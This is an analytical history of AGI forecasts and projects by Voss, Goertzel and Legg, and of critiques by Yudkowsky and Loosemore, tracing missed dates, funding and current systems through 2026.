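The notice shows what Voss thought the job required eight months before he gave his estimate. A team of 20 would supply 60 person-years of labour in three years, and a team of 30 would supply 180 in six. This was a far more serious plan than the former Webmind employee's three months of work alone. But the company still only hoped to fill the posts in the notice, and it had not yet hired the person who was to fill them.

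The move to full-scale development also implied that the research had succeeded, since it makes sense to hire 30 engineers only once a company knows what they should build. The tests in Voss's chapter could have shown that a small system learned simple tasks, but not that the same design would learn language or logic, because the team had put both off.

### Nothing left to invent

Voss (2006) said that he was making several controversial statements, including the estimate, that he had no room to support. He held that the pieces of the puzzle were already available and that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented", which he knew was a strong claim. He based both his forecast of AGI in less than ten years and his company's shorter estimate on it.

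Voss expected the AGI he was promising by the end of 2011 to reach a threshold that educators call "ready to learn", at which it would know enough to study from books by itself. It would then become a good programmer, understand its own design and improve it. He thought this self-improvement would take months and make the AGI substantially more capable than people at reasoning and solving problems.

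He made a similar forecast in a 2007 talk. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he predicted AGI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and shortcuts probably existed. AGI would then probably arrive by 2012, close to the end of the range he had given for his company.

Voss's design drew on published methods for learning from stored examples, growing networks and matching inexact patterns, and he described his main innovation as choosing and combining them. He also believed that abstract thought, language and logic needed no new basic functions, only more elaborate uses of the abilities an animal has. If he was right, a team that had built those abilities would have mostly engineering and teaching left to do.

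But Voss's own chapter lists much work still to come. The system could not yet maintain a context for an extended period or process ideas without sensory input. It also lacked deduction, advanced categories, more complex behaviour, structured language and problem-solving methods. It did not yet have abstract concepts either, although Voss considered concepts probably the most important aspect of an AGI design and called forming them without help a key test of intelligence.

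He said that all these abilities would grow out of the lower-level ones. Deduction would work "through selective concept activation", meaning that the system would reason by activating the right concepts. This left open how the system would pick those concepts, the same problem the Novamente team faced with inference control.

Voss also named five areas that he considered crucial and "sadly under-researched", including learning continuously without a teacher, handling patterns that unfold over time, and letting a system tune itself. He published no evidence that his company had solved all five between August 2002 and December 2005, but it kept some of its algorithms secret, so outsiders could not rule it out.

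Voss may have been right that all the "fundamental technology" already existed, if the term means broad methods such as pattern matching and learning from reward. But combining those methods into a mind could take decades, because nobody knew which combination would work. Webmind had a component for every part of the mind and was still not a thinking machine. Voss's premise supports an estimate of three to six years only if it means that the company already knew how to build the missing abilities, and he himself called the key assumption behind that belief controversial.

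Later developments give a further, though disputed, reason for doubt. Voss and Jovanović date the breakthrough in neural networks to around 2012, when researchers worked out how to train them with massive amounts of data and computing power. That was just after the last date in Voss's estimate. A reader who thinks today's language models are on the way to AGI will conclude that an essential method was missing in 2005. Voss and Jovanović think those models are the wrong route, so for them the breakthrough doesn't count against the premise.

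Voss's lecture also gave no budget for the 2005 estimate, although he had written in 2002 that scaling the system up to human-level storage and processing would take "very substantial resources". He did not say whether the estimate assumed that the company would fill all its posts.

### Answering the telephone

In 2008, the first year in Voss's range, Adaptive AI completed what it called its first-generation AGI engine. The company used the engine to start SmartAction, which sold automated telephone calls to other companies.

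Voss freely admitted that the engine's abilities fell far short of a person's, according to io9's *I'm Sorry, I Can't Connect Your Call, Dave*, which summarises a report in New Scientist. But he thought it much smarter than other telephone systems. It could follow a conversation well enough to work out whom a caller meant by "she" or "you". If the line went dead, it could call back and resume where it had left off. Voss told Emerj that people hated talking to a computer on the phone and that his would make them "hate it less".

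These abilities were useful, and working out what pronouns refer to is a real problem in language understanding. But outsiders can learn little about general intelligence from a working telephone service unless they know how much the system learned and how much its programmers wrote for each customer. Voss's later remarks suggest that the programmers wrote a large share.

Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* reports that he said selling the technology had helped to confirm the company's approach but had shifted the work entirely from general AI to solutions for particular customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. He resumed it in 2014 through a separate company, AGI Innovations.

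### How commerce narrows a company

Voss attributed this to "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". He told Emerj that these pressures arise because writing human knowledge directly into a system is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results.

Suppose a customer wants a telephone system that books repairs. A programmer might write the necessary rules in a week, while teaching a general learner to understand repairs might take months, and it might still make mistakes. A company that needs the income will write the rules, then write another set when the next customer wants something different. After a few years the product works well, but the general learner has hardly improved.

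Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI Trap" and say it affects more than just companies with customers. People want to show the most progress in the shortest time, so even a well-funded team with a good theory may solve a problem with its own intelligence instead of improving the machine's. Researchers who compete on standard tests face the same temptation.

This partly explains the missed date. If the research stopped in 2008, the company had worked on it for at most three years after the lecture, the shortest time Voss had allowed. The dates alone don't show what another three years of uninterrupted work would have produced. Commercial work had slowed Novamente too, but Voss's company had reached full-scale development before it turned to commercial work.

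The explanation is weaker as a defence of the estimate itself. In 2002 Voss had expected generality to be a commercial advantage, because customers would train his system instead of paying for programming, and adapting it to a new field would be quick and inexpensive. He thought even the early, animal-level version should be highly competitive in work that required a system to adapt by itself. If the engine had learned that well by 2008, teaching it would have been the cheapest way to serve a new customer, and each sale would have improved the research. Programmers found it cheaper to write rules because the engine did not yet learn well enough.

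Voss could answer that he had never expected an unfinished general system to beat a specialised one at everything. He wrote in 2002 that generality greatly reduces efficiency, and that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to direct air traffic. A young child has far more general intelligence than a telephone menu but would be worse at booking repairs. On this view, hand-written rules work better until a machine is nearly as intelligent as a person, and then suddenly work worse. Voss similarly told Emerj that narrow applications are preferable "until you get close to human level intelligence". If so, the 2008 engine was not close to that level after more than six years of work, although 2008 was the earliest year in which he had expected AGI.

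In his 2002 chapter, he also warned that commercial considerations sometimes take over a project's direction, and recommended a clear plan for reaching human-level intelligence as protection. He assigned commercial performance to separate lines of development for the same reason. Yet the company's purpose had been to sell what it built since its first announcement, and it had always needed money. The estimate of three to six years should have allowed for the time the company would spend earning money, but it left very little time for that.

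Voss fell into the trap even though he knew about it. In *The Secret is Out*, he recalls that around 2019 a later AGI prototype gave several impressive demonstrations, and that the company soon went back to call centres. To make the system reliable quickly, the staff added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business, stepping into the trap "with eyes wide open". He had by then spent more than a decade explaining why this stops research, which suggests that the pressure was very strong and that the prototype could not yet do the work without the rules.

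Voss and Jovanović wrote in *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) that progress towards AGI had been much slower than "expected or necessary", which they attributed to a lack of focus on what human-like thinking requires. This explanation fits most of the field better than it fits Adaptive AI, whose founder had spent years on that question before he hired anyone.

Voss was not much more cautious after missing the date. In April 2014 IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, published a notice of an interview that covered his "[revised] optimism and timeline", but the notice did not give the new figures. He mentioned 18 months and three years to Emerj when they discussed how soon near-human AGI might have practical uses in the market, though the interviewer came away with no firm date.

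## 2007 to 2011: critics, the builders' replies and a survey

By 2007 some of the builders' sharpest critics shared their goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Loosemore both thought AGI was possible and important, so Goertzel could not dismiss them as academics who had given up on it. But they doubted that he or anyone else yet knew enough to build it.

### Boxes with labels

*Dreams of AI Design* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short essay on how a design for a mind can feel complete while its parts explain nothing. People feel familiar with attention and judgment after decades of using them, but they mostly don't notice how their brains do either. If someone draws a box, labels it "attention" and connects it to other boxes, the diagram seems to make sense because anyone who looks at it fills in the missing behaviour from their own experience.

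Yudkowsky's example was Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood and that humans, with their large brains, were therefore calmer and more contemplative. A designer who believed this might try to make a computer contemplative by cooling it. Yudkowsky thought many modern ideas were no better. Someone who says that contemplation "emerges" from many neurons can still predict what a contemplative machine would do only by imagining a contemplative person.

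A real explanation replaces the mental word with something a machine can calculate. A chess programmer can talk forever about prudent moves, but the program needs a search tree, which lists the possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. For evidence, Yudkowsky's example was Bayes's theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H|E) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E, and P(E|H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true.

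He took another example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar alarm goes off and the owner suspects a burglary, but stops worrying after hearing of a small earthquake. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes happen independently, each on 1% of nights, and the alarm sounds whenever either happens and never otherwise. The alarm sounds on 1.99% of nights, so the chance of a burglary when it sounds is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%. Once the owner learns of the earthquake, the chance drops back to 1%. A program can calculate these probabilities without any feeling for what counts as a good reason.

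The essay does not mention Webmind, Novamente or Adaptive AI, and its criticism applies to some parts of their work more than others. Novamente's formula for deduction meets Yudkowsky's standard, because it computes some numbers from others without anyone imagining a reasoner. Voss's remark that deduction would work "through selective concept activation" does not meet it, and neither does Goertzel's check of the Webmind design against a psychology textbook. Novamente's account of the self partly meets it, since it specifies a process, finding patterns in the system's own behaviour, but gives no reason to expect that the result would work as a self.

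Yudkowsky also advised investors to give no money to anyone who said that an AI would do something "just like humans". They should ask for an explanation of how the program worked and why it would succeed, without any mention of people. He argued that aeroplanes would fly just as well if birds had never existed. This advice was awkward for Voss, who had argued from the small biological step between apes and humans, and for Goertzel, who had argued from children who grow up to be scientists.

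A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of AI Design*, a later repost, thought Yudkowsky was too critical of emergence, because saying what something emerges from narrows the search for an explanation, even if it is far from a full answer. The same reader thought investors should ask builders to be specific. For example, others can check a builder's promise that a program will pass for human as often as the average person does in a stated version of the Turing test.

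Later events also count against part of the essay. Yudkowsky mocked people who built a large neural network "just like the human brain" and were shocked when nothing much happened. Large neural networks have since learned to converse and write programs, although their makers cannot explain most of what happens inside them. People could therefore build capable systems without the kind of understanding he demanded. But they could not have said in advance when they would succeed, as the builders claimed to do when they offered schedules.

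### Goertzel's figures

Goertzel joined the discussion of the essay after others mentioned him. He thought it reasonably likely that his current design, OpenCogPrime, could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years, between 2011 and 2018. The design was similar to Novamente's. Some of its programmers were volunteers, and others were paid by Novamente or the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

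He admitted that he had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates. He had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people, and this was his best judgment. He wrote that it might be a mistake, but not "a naive or stupid mistake".

He thought $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, would be ample to establish with reasonable certainty whether the design was good enough for human-level AGI. He also thought that, with great care and not too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results in as little as three years. That would total $4.5 million, more than double the $2 million he had expected in 2001 to need to finish Webmind's thinking machine. He thought volunteers might succeed without funding, though this would be particularly difficult.

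Goertzel said that, as far as he could recall, he had always assumed adequate funding in his projections. The record mostly supports him. But he also acknowledged that Webmind had been well funded for a brief period. The company still missed its date for version 1.0 during that time.

Goertzel cared more about knowing what to do than about how long it would take. In his reply, he said that if his estimate of three to ten years was too low by a factor of five, making it 15 to 50 years, he would consider the work about equally worthwhile. He was therefore prepared to work on a project that might not finish until the 2050s. A factor of ten, or 30 to 100 years, would give him pause, and he might then turn to brain scanning, quantum computers or a completely different design.

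That is a sensible attitude for a scientist with a lifelong goal, but an investor needs to know whether the money will last until there is something to sell. A factor of five can turn a good investment into a total loss.

### What controls the reasoning

In late 2007, Loosemore argued on a mailing list for AGI researchers that Novamente's intelligence would depend on the machinery that decided which inferences to make and how far to pursue them. The rules of inference, he argued, only ensured that the system drew sound conclusions from what it already believed. Goertzel's team agreed that making these decisions, a problem called inference control, was very hard, but expected the system's other components to help.

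Loosemore doubted that they would, because he thought a mind was a complex system, meaning that nobody can work out its overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow. A traffic jam, for example, can form on a motorway even though every driver is trying to keep moving, and someone who studied a single car would not see it coming. Each mechanism in a small AGI prototype might do what its designer intended, but in a large one the interactions between mechanisms would start to dominate, and the system would no longer behave as its designer expected.

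Loosemore warned that a design decision could cause problems that no adjustment of the settings would fix. This is more serious than the difficulty of tuning Webmind, whose engineers assumed that a good combination of settings existed. If Loosemore was right, there might be no such combination, and the team could tune for years without learning that the design was at fault.

His remedy was to stay as close as possible to the human mind, keep the framework simple, and put off detailed decisions for as long as possible. He wanted researchers to build and test large numbers of systems to see which ones worked. This approach might succeed, but nobody could predict when, because nobody knew how many systems it would take.

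Porter (2007), in *Evidence complexity can be controlled by guiding hands*, defended the builders in a reply on the same list. Some existing programs used complexity for a purpose, such as Copycat, which finds analogies between strings of letters. Porter agreed that researchers should explore such programs on a much larger scale and that problems would appear as the programs grew. It was an open question how hard those problems would be, but Porter expected most systems of Novamente's type to cope if they were intelligently designed.

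Goertzel replied that Loosemore's argument also rested on intuition. This was fair, since Loosemore held that the nature of complex systems ruled out a proof even in principle. But Loosemore needed his intuition only to justify doubt, while Goertzel's timetable of three to ten years depended on his own intuition being right, and nobody had yet run the complete set of components together at a large scale.

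Another member of the list had read the detailed Novamente design, liked it, and believed that someone could build an AGI on top of it. This reader still found big "a miracle happens here" holes, for instance where the system was supposed to reason by analogy. The reader thought the design was promising partly because so much of it was undecided that it could be stretched in almost any direction. An estimate of the remaining work would also have to cover those undecided parts.

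### Who tries to build AGI

Yudkowsky next criticized the builders themselves. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a lunch with the leader of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, plenty of computing power and probably a staff, but he was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that people could start an AGI project without passing any test, even one on how natural intelligence arose.

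He then gave a general explanation. In the field's early days, brilliant people such as John McCarthy tried to build general intelligence because no one knew that it was hard. McCarthy eventually realised that he could not do it. Half a century later, someone as able as Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, knew what he could and could not do and had a successful career in mainstream AI. Those still working on AGI were disproportionately people who did not see the difficulty. Yudkowsky found them cleverer than the average attendee at an ordinary AI conference, but less clever than the field's leading figures.

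Voss had blamed grants and journals for drawing able people away from AGI, while Yudkowsky thought they had left because they understood the problem. These explanations can both be partly true, and neither man had much evidence beyond the people he had met. But if Yudkowsky was even partly right, a builder's confidence was weak evidence of how close the goal was. He wrote that he did not panic when yet another project promised general intelligence within five years. A commenter asked which companies other than A2I2 (Voss's Adaptive AI) were promising that.

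The essay also contains a story that illustrates the builders' position well. At the age of 12, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test and learn from experience. He finished most of the components, including the code that split sentences into words and a nice user interface, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. Aaronson added in the comments that he had never really expected to succeed but had learned something from the attempt, and he thought that AGI researchers might also achieve something useful even if they missed their stated goal.

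Goertzel replied in the comments that he did not trust Yudkowsky to assess people who thought very differently from himself. He argued that human intelligence came in many forms and that, since nobody understood AGI, nobody could say which form would matter most for building it. A researcher Yudkowsky rated as mediocre might be outstanding in some way Yudkowsky could not recognise. Goertzel, a lifelong atheist, saw no reason why a creationist could not solve the scientific and engineering problems.

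Yudkowsky answered that he was making only crude distinctions and had no better standard to use. Another commenter pointed out that it was inconsistent to give little weight to celebrated AI researchers who said human-level AI was far off, because they could not know, while claiming to see from a brief chat that someone could never solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that judging people was far easier than predicting when AI would arrive. Goertzel's point about different kinds of intelligence is a reasonable defence of the researchers but a weaker defence of their predicted dates. If nobody knew which abilities the problem required, nobody could say how long people with those abilities would take.

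Yudkowsky had been an overconfident builder himself. The anonymous list Boys Who Cried AI, a weak source, attributes to him a 2001 forecast pointing to 2010. A better source is his own essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published two days after the essay on AI scientists. In it he recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He saw that they would have been disastrous, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, and that he had failed to change his mind for about six years. His main worry was safety, since he now believed that a mistake in a powerful AGI could kill everyone.

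He also described a social pressure that affects every conditional promise. People at an AGI conference could gain respect by having working code, and a little by saying they were ready to write it once they had funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. AGI researchers either claimed to know how to build an AGI or worked on narrow AI, and people still trying to find out how had no respectable place in the field. This gives an honest researcher with an incomplete theory a strong reason to say that what is missing is money.

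Yudkowsky's alternative, waiting to build until the theory was complete, had problems too. A reply apparently written by Shane Legg argued that people who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. A harsher commenter noted that a position that is never tested can never fail. The builders had at least risked being proved wrong, and their missed dates gave the critics evidence.

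### Twenty-one specialists

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel asked some of the people Yudkowsky had described when they expected human-level AI. They surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the rest worked for independent research organisations, information technology organisations or large corporations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

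In the questionnaire, participants estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. For each, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. They then answered again assuming enormous extra funding.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the respondents' median dates for AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The respondents were specialists who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, and AI Impacts notes that they were probably much more optimistic than other researchers. In a 2006 poll of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

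Yet even the AGI specialists were far more cautious than the builders. A year earlier, Goertzel had estimated that his own design would succeed by 2018 at the latest. The median participant gave any program a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020. Goertzel assumed adequate funding, while the participants assumed the usual level, so their answers about extra funding are important to the comparison.

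When asked to assume massive funding, the experts moved their dates for AGI by only a few years. The question was meant to mention $100 billion, but a typing error made it $1 billion for some participants. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money could not hurry. One said that AGI would need tools built from earlier tools, and that these would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several thought that massive funding would slow the field down, since scholars would turn to administration and making money. They recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded, followed a single approach and failed. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic paper on the survey, described the experts as sceptical about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

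Goertzel had never asked for anywhere near $100 billion, so the survey did not test his claim directly. Someone could think a vast programme would waste money and still believe that a small, well-chosen team needed only a few million dollars. Several participants did recommend modest grants to a variety of groups. But $100 billion would pay for 10,000 projects at the $10 million a year that Goertzel called ample, and even the mistyped $1 billion would pay for 100. If the participants had believed that some existing team had the right design and lacked only money, they should have expected that team to get some of it and finish early. Most participants evidently did not believe this, unless they thought the funders would overlook the right team.

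The finding is more credible because it went against the interests of the participants, who, as Goertzel and colleagues pointed out, would have gained most from the extra money. Goertzel published it even though it went against his own interests too.

A strong majority of the specialists did agree with him that an integrative design was more likely to produce AGI than any single technique. But AGI was still an unformulated problem for them. They disagreed widely about the order of the milestones and how long each would take, though none expected superhuman AI to come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passed the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. The term "Turing test" was ambiguous,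 and the researchers told those who asked to think of a conversation lasting an hour instead of five minutes.

The survey did not change Goertzel's view of his own project. In October 2010, in *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010), he still treated funding as the constraint. He estimated that 40% of his design was finished, the same figure he had given in early 2007. He explained that Novamente had chosen those parts mostly because its customers' projects needed them, and that they were not always the best foundation for AGI. OpenCog seemed likely to have money for a handful of full-time staff over the next couple of years. Goertzel found the long wait frustrating but also useful, because he and his colleagues had repeatedly reviewed and improved the design. Those improvements were valuable, but they also suggest that the design had been less ready to build in 2001 or 2007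 than he had believed.

### Legg's forecast

Legg knew Goertzel's and Voss's ideas from working with both men, but he did not adopt their timetables. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a blog post from the end of 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He replaced that single date with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some probability to dates in the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

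| Who | Date of estimate | What was to happen | Range | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | 2008 | Human-level AGI from his own design, with adequate funding | 2011 to 2018 | None given |
| AGI-09 participants, medians | March 2009 | Any program passes the Turing test | 2020 (10%) to 2075 (90%) | 2040 |
| Legg | December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI by any method | 2018 to 2036 (90% confidence) | 2025 most likely, 2028 on average |

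Legg began with hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and found that people who had predicted an end to the trend in 1990 and 2000 had been wrong. He expected about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A personal computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³, and he had read that such cards trained large neural networks roughly 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. He concluded that computing power would probably not hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with this too, because researchers could try more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

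He looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists were making quick progress on how it learns from reward, and leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how this worked. The cortex, which handles much of perception and thought, was a much harder problem. He doubted that neuroscientists' explanations of it would help AGI researchers within five years. But he guessed that within ten years other researchers, working on neural networks and related methods, would have something powerful enough to substitute for the cortex.

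Legg's date was an arrival forecast rather than a completion estimate, because he had no design to finish. He based it on what thousands of other people were already producing, and it did not depend on investors choosing a particular team or on his own work. If one line of research failed, another might still succeed on time, whereas a single wrong idea in a design can ruin a completion estimate.

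The forecast was also easier to check along the way, because anyone could see whether computers were following his curve and whether learning methods were improving.

The weakest part of Legg's forecast was the algorithms. He could measure the growth of computing power, but his estimate of ten years for replacing the cortex was a guess. He was also very confident for a question with so many unknowns. His 2009 range left at most a 10% chance for all the years after 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance to the years after 2050, though elsewhere he described his forecast as unchanged. His central date moved much less, and in the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* he still expected AGI around 2028.

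Carl Shulman, a commenter on the 2009 post, asked why equally knowledgeable people did not make similar predictions, and what justified 90% confidence if they disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together. The few he had asked gave roughly similar dates, but he admitted they were probably a biased selection. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but cognitive science seemed to him almost like philosophy. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

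## 2009 to 2026: what became of the projects and the promises

In 2010, within a year of posting his forecast, Legg co-founded DeepMind, which did the kind of research he expected to succeed. Goertzel and Voss kept to their own designs. Each eventually brought in far more than the $2 million Goertzel had once asked for, and both were still working towards AGI in 2026.

### The token sale

OpenCog began the 2010s with about 40% of its design implemented and the prospect of funding for a handful of staff. A crowdfunding campaign in 2013 evidently changed little, because Goertzel wrote only at the end of 2017, in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

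The money came through SingularityNET, an organisation he had founded that year to create a marketplace where anyone could buy and sell AI services. No single company would control the marketplace, which would run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Users would pay in digital tokens. In a press release of 22 December, reprinted by FinSMEs (2017), SingularityNET announced that it had sold every token on offer in under a minute, for $36 million. Would-be buyers had asked for ten times as much, so SingularityNET capped individual purchases.

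In 2008 Goertzel had thought that $1.5 million a year might be enough, and the token sale raised enough to cover 24 years at that rate. If all the money had gone to a team working on his design from the start of 2018, the three years he had hoped for would have ended at the close of 2020.

In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 interview for the podcast Doom Debates, Goertzel said that since 2017 the focus had largely been on decentralised infrastructure, so that an AGI could run on computers around the world without a central owner. He sees this as a way to keep any one government or company from controlling the first AGI. That is a serious aim, but it is different from finishing the AGI. The sale therefore raised the amount he had once said he needed, but only part of the money went to the purpose he had named. Unlike the shortage of money in 2001, this was largely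 his own choice.

In 2024 SingularityNET's token merged with those of two other projects to form the token of the ASI Alliance, named after artificial superintelligence. Goertzel joked that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". On the day of the interview, the ASI tokens had a total market value of $541 million. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and selling a large share of them would have pushed the price down, so the alliance could not have spent that sum on research. But it kept a reserve of tokens to pay developers.

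### Hyperon and its missing tests

OpenCog Hyperon is the current version of Goertzel's design. As in Novamente, it keeps its knowledge in a network of Atoms, and PLN and the attention economy work on that network. The main additions are MeTTa, a programming language suited to programs that modify themselves, and software for running the whole system across many machines. Goertzel told Shapira that this infrastructure had taken three years and "now basically works", and that his team was moving a couple of decades of prototypes onto it. The team had therefore not yet run the full set of components together at a large scale, which was the experiment he and Loosemore had argued about in 2007.

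The team had also released a prototype of OmegaClaw, an agent that combines parts of Hyperon with a large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The LLM repeatedly takes actions and checks the results, while a symbolic memory records what the agent did and why. If a user suggests an improvement, OmegaClaw will rewrite its own code during the conversation. It sometimes disabled itself this way, so the team changed it to test each modification on a copy first.

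Goertzel said OmegaClaw was the first thing in his AGI career to show far more capability than he thought he had put into it. He admitted that it was "piggybacking on LLMs" and that its advantages did not necessarily show up on benchmarks. He had expected a small team to build a mind cheaply, but OmegaClaw owed much of its ability to networks that far richer companies had trained.

In the summer of 2026, after that year's AGI conference in San Francisco, Goertzel proposed in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* letting groups of OmegaClaw agents help build their successors. The agents would add one mechanism to the system, test the result against the previous version, tune it, and keep or drop it. While working out the details with colleagues, he noticed that they had no set of tests. He tried to devise simple, elegant ones but failed. The team settled on a large collection of simulated environments,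 including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory.

The plan is much stricter than Goertzel's approach with Webmind, when he checked the design against a psychology textbook. He wants the weakest abilities to improve along with the strong ones, and he would not count one impressive demonstration as progress. The team would compare versions with and without each mechanism to find out what it contributes. Three mechanisms can be combined in eight ways, which is manageable, but 20 can be combined in more than a million.

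The team would therefore have to judge most mechanisms one at a time, which works only if each shows some benefit before the others are added. Goertzel accepts that all 20 together might produce a jump in intelligence that no 19 of them would reveal, but he still expects any good component to raise some of the scores. He called the scheme a hypothesis and listed ways it could fail, including that the mechanisms might not reinforce one another. His example of a mechanism to add was a new method of inference control, the problem his team had found so difficult in 2008.

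### Goertzel's new dates

By the 2020s Goertzel's predictions had become much steadier. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reports that at a 2024 summit he expected human-level AI within three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032. In January 2026, he wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that a breakthrough that year was "possible, not probable" and that his best guess was 2027 or 2028. That spring, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that AGI could come in as little as 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. He told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, though it might be 2027 or 2032.

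These are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they don't depend on any particular investor. But Goertzel also told Shapira that he thought he could get there before the big technology companies and the Chinese government. For that to happen, his own project would also have to finish by about 2029. In his spring post, he appealed for people and capital for OpenBGI, a new organisation with a charitable arm and a commercial one, and wrote that he believed he knew how to build a human-level AGI. A few months later, his team was still designing the tests that would show whether a change to its system brought it any closer, so it had little basis for knowing that it was ahead.

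When Shapira also asked about the old ten-year prediction, Goertzel replied that it had depended on really trying, which the species "certainly didn't". In his view, governments and large companies began to try only after ChatGPT impressed them. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the ten years would end around the end of 2032, the latest of the dates he mentioned to Shapira.

This is the best defence of the prediction, and it has some merit, because the field did move much faster once the money arrived. Shapira granted that an earlier effort could have saved a few years. But trillion-dollar companies did most of the work, and they built a kind of system that Goertzel considers inadequate by itself. Their progress doesn't show what his own design would have done with a few million dollars.

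Goertzel also recalled agreeing with Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2029. Over the next few years he publicly named 2015, 2016 and 2020, so his recollection fits the record only if 2029 was the date he expected without any special effort. He now says that Kurzweil's curves already reflected people's reluctance to fund unproven technology. An investor in 2007 who wanted to know when AGI would probably arrive, rather than when it could if everyone tried, needed the later date.

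### Voss and Aigo

Voss returned to research sooner. According to Futurism, he formed AGI Innovations early in 2014, after his years at SmartAction, and the company secured $4 million and began a 30-month project to turn the earlier work into a prototype of a new engine. The engine was supposed to understand language in depth, connect words with perception, and begin to monitor its own thinking.

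This time Voss had funding, and a prototype appeared roughly on schedule, thirty months from 2014 being 2016 or 2017. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* describes it as a very powerful prototype of a personal assistant, called Aigo, and dates the company of that name to 2017. Voss had promised a prototype, so he kept his promise. The biography credits Aigo with memory, reasoning and continuing conversation, but gives no test scores to show how far those abilities went.

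Aigo became a commercial product. Intel's podcast described it as a "chat bot with a brain" and named the florist 1-800-Flowers among its users. Voss says the commercial version of his technology has brought in more than $100 million from business customers. He and Jovanović nevertheless opened *Concepts is All You Need* in 2023 by conceding that there had been little demonstrable progress towards AGI in the 20 years or so since the term appeared. They were referring to the whole field, including the makers of ChatGPT, but the statement also applies to Voss's engines.

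In late 2024 Voss went back to AGI full time. His team took the latest commercial engine, removed the hand-written rules and specialised code, and restored vision and other senses. The system runs on a single ordinary computer and does not use the training method behind LLMs. About half of the 12 staff are what Voss calls AI psychologists, who write lessons and tests for it as if for a growing child, starting at the level of a three-year-old.

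Voss aimed to build a system that could learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker can learn, with no more material, help or time than the worker would need. An employer could test that, whereas nobody could have tested the goals for Webmind's first version. About a year into the project, Voss reported that the system had the language and reasoning of a child of three or four, after less than ten person-years of work, and that the team was moving on to the level of a five-year-old.

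He estimated that adult-level AGI would take another 18 to 24 months if he could add about 50 people. A staff of 62 would supply between 93 and 124 person-years in that time, so he was allowing at least nine times as much labour to get from age four to adulthood as for everything up to age four. He did not explain how he reached the 18-to-24-month estimate or give scores for the child levels, although he said the team checked those levels with its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests. The estimate also depends on the assumption that a program which passes for a four-year-old will develop as children do, which was the weak point of the Israeli company's plan for Hal.

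Voss wrote that the project was "not at a research stage but rather in full development mode" and that more people would solve the remaining engineering problems. His company had already announced this move from research to development in April 2005. He was still looking for a partner to pay for the staff. If each person cost $200,000 a year, 50 people for two years would cost $20 million, a fifth of the revenue his technology had already earned. Most of that revenue presumably went on serving customers, so he may not have been able to fund the work himself, but even with commercial success on this scale he still lacked the research team he wanted. In February 2026, FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a notice for a talk by Voss, described the engine as a "proto-AGI" undergoing an upgrade to full human-level intelligence.

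### How general-purpose systems came about

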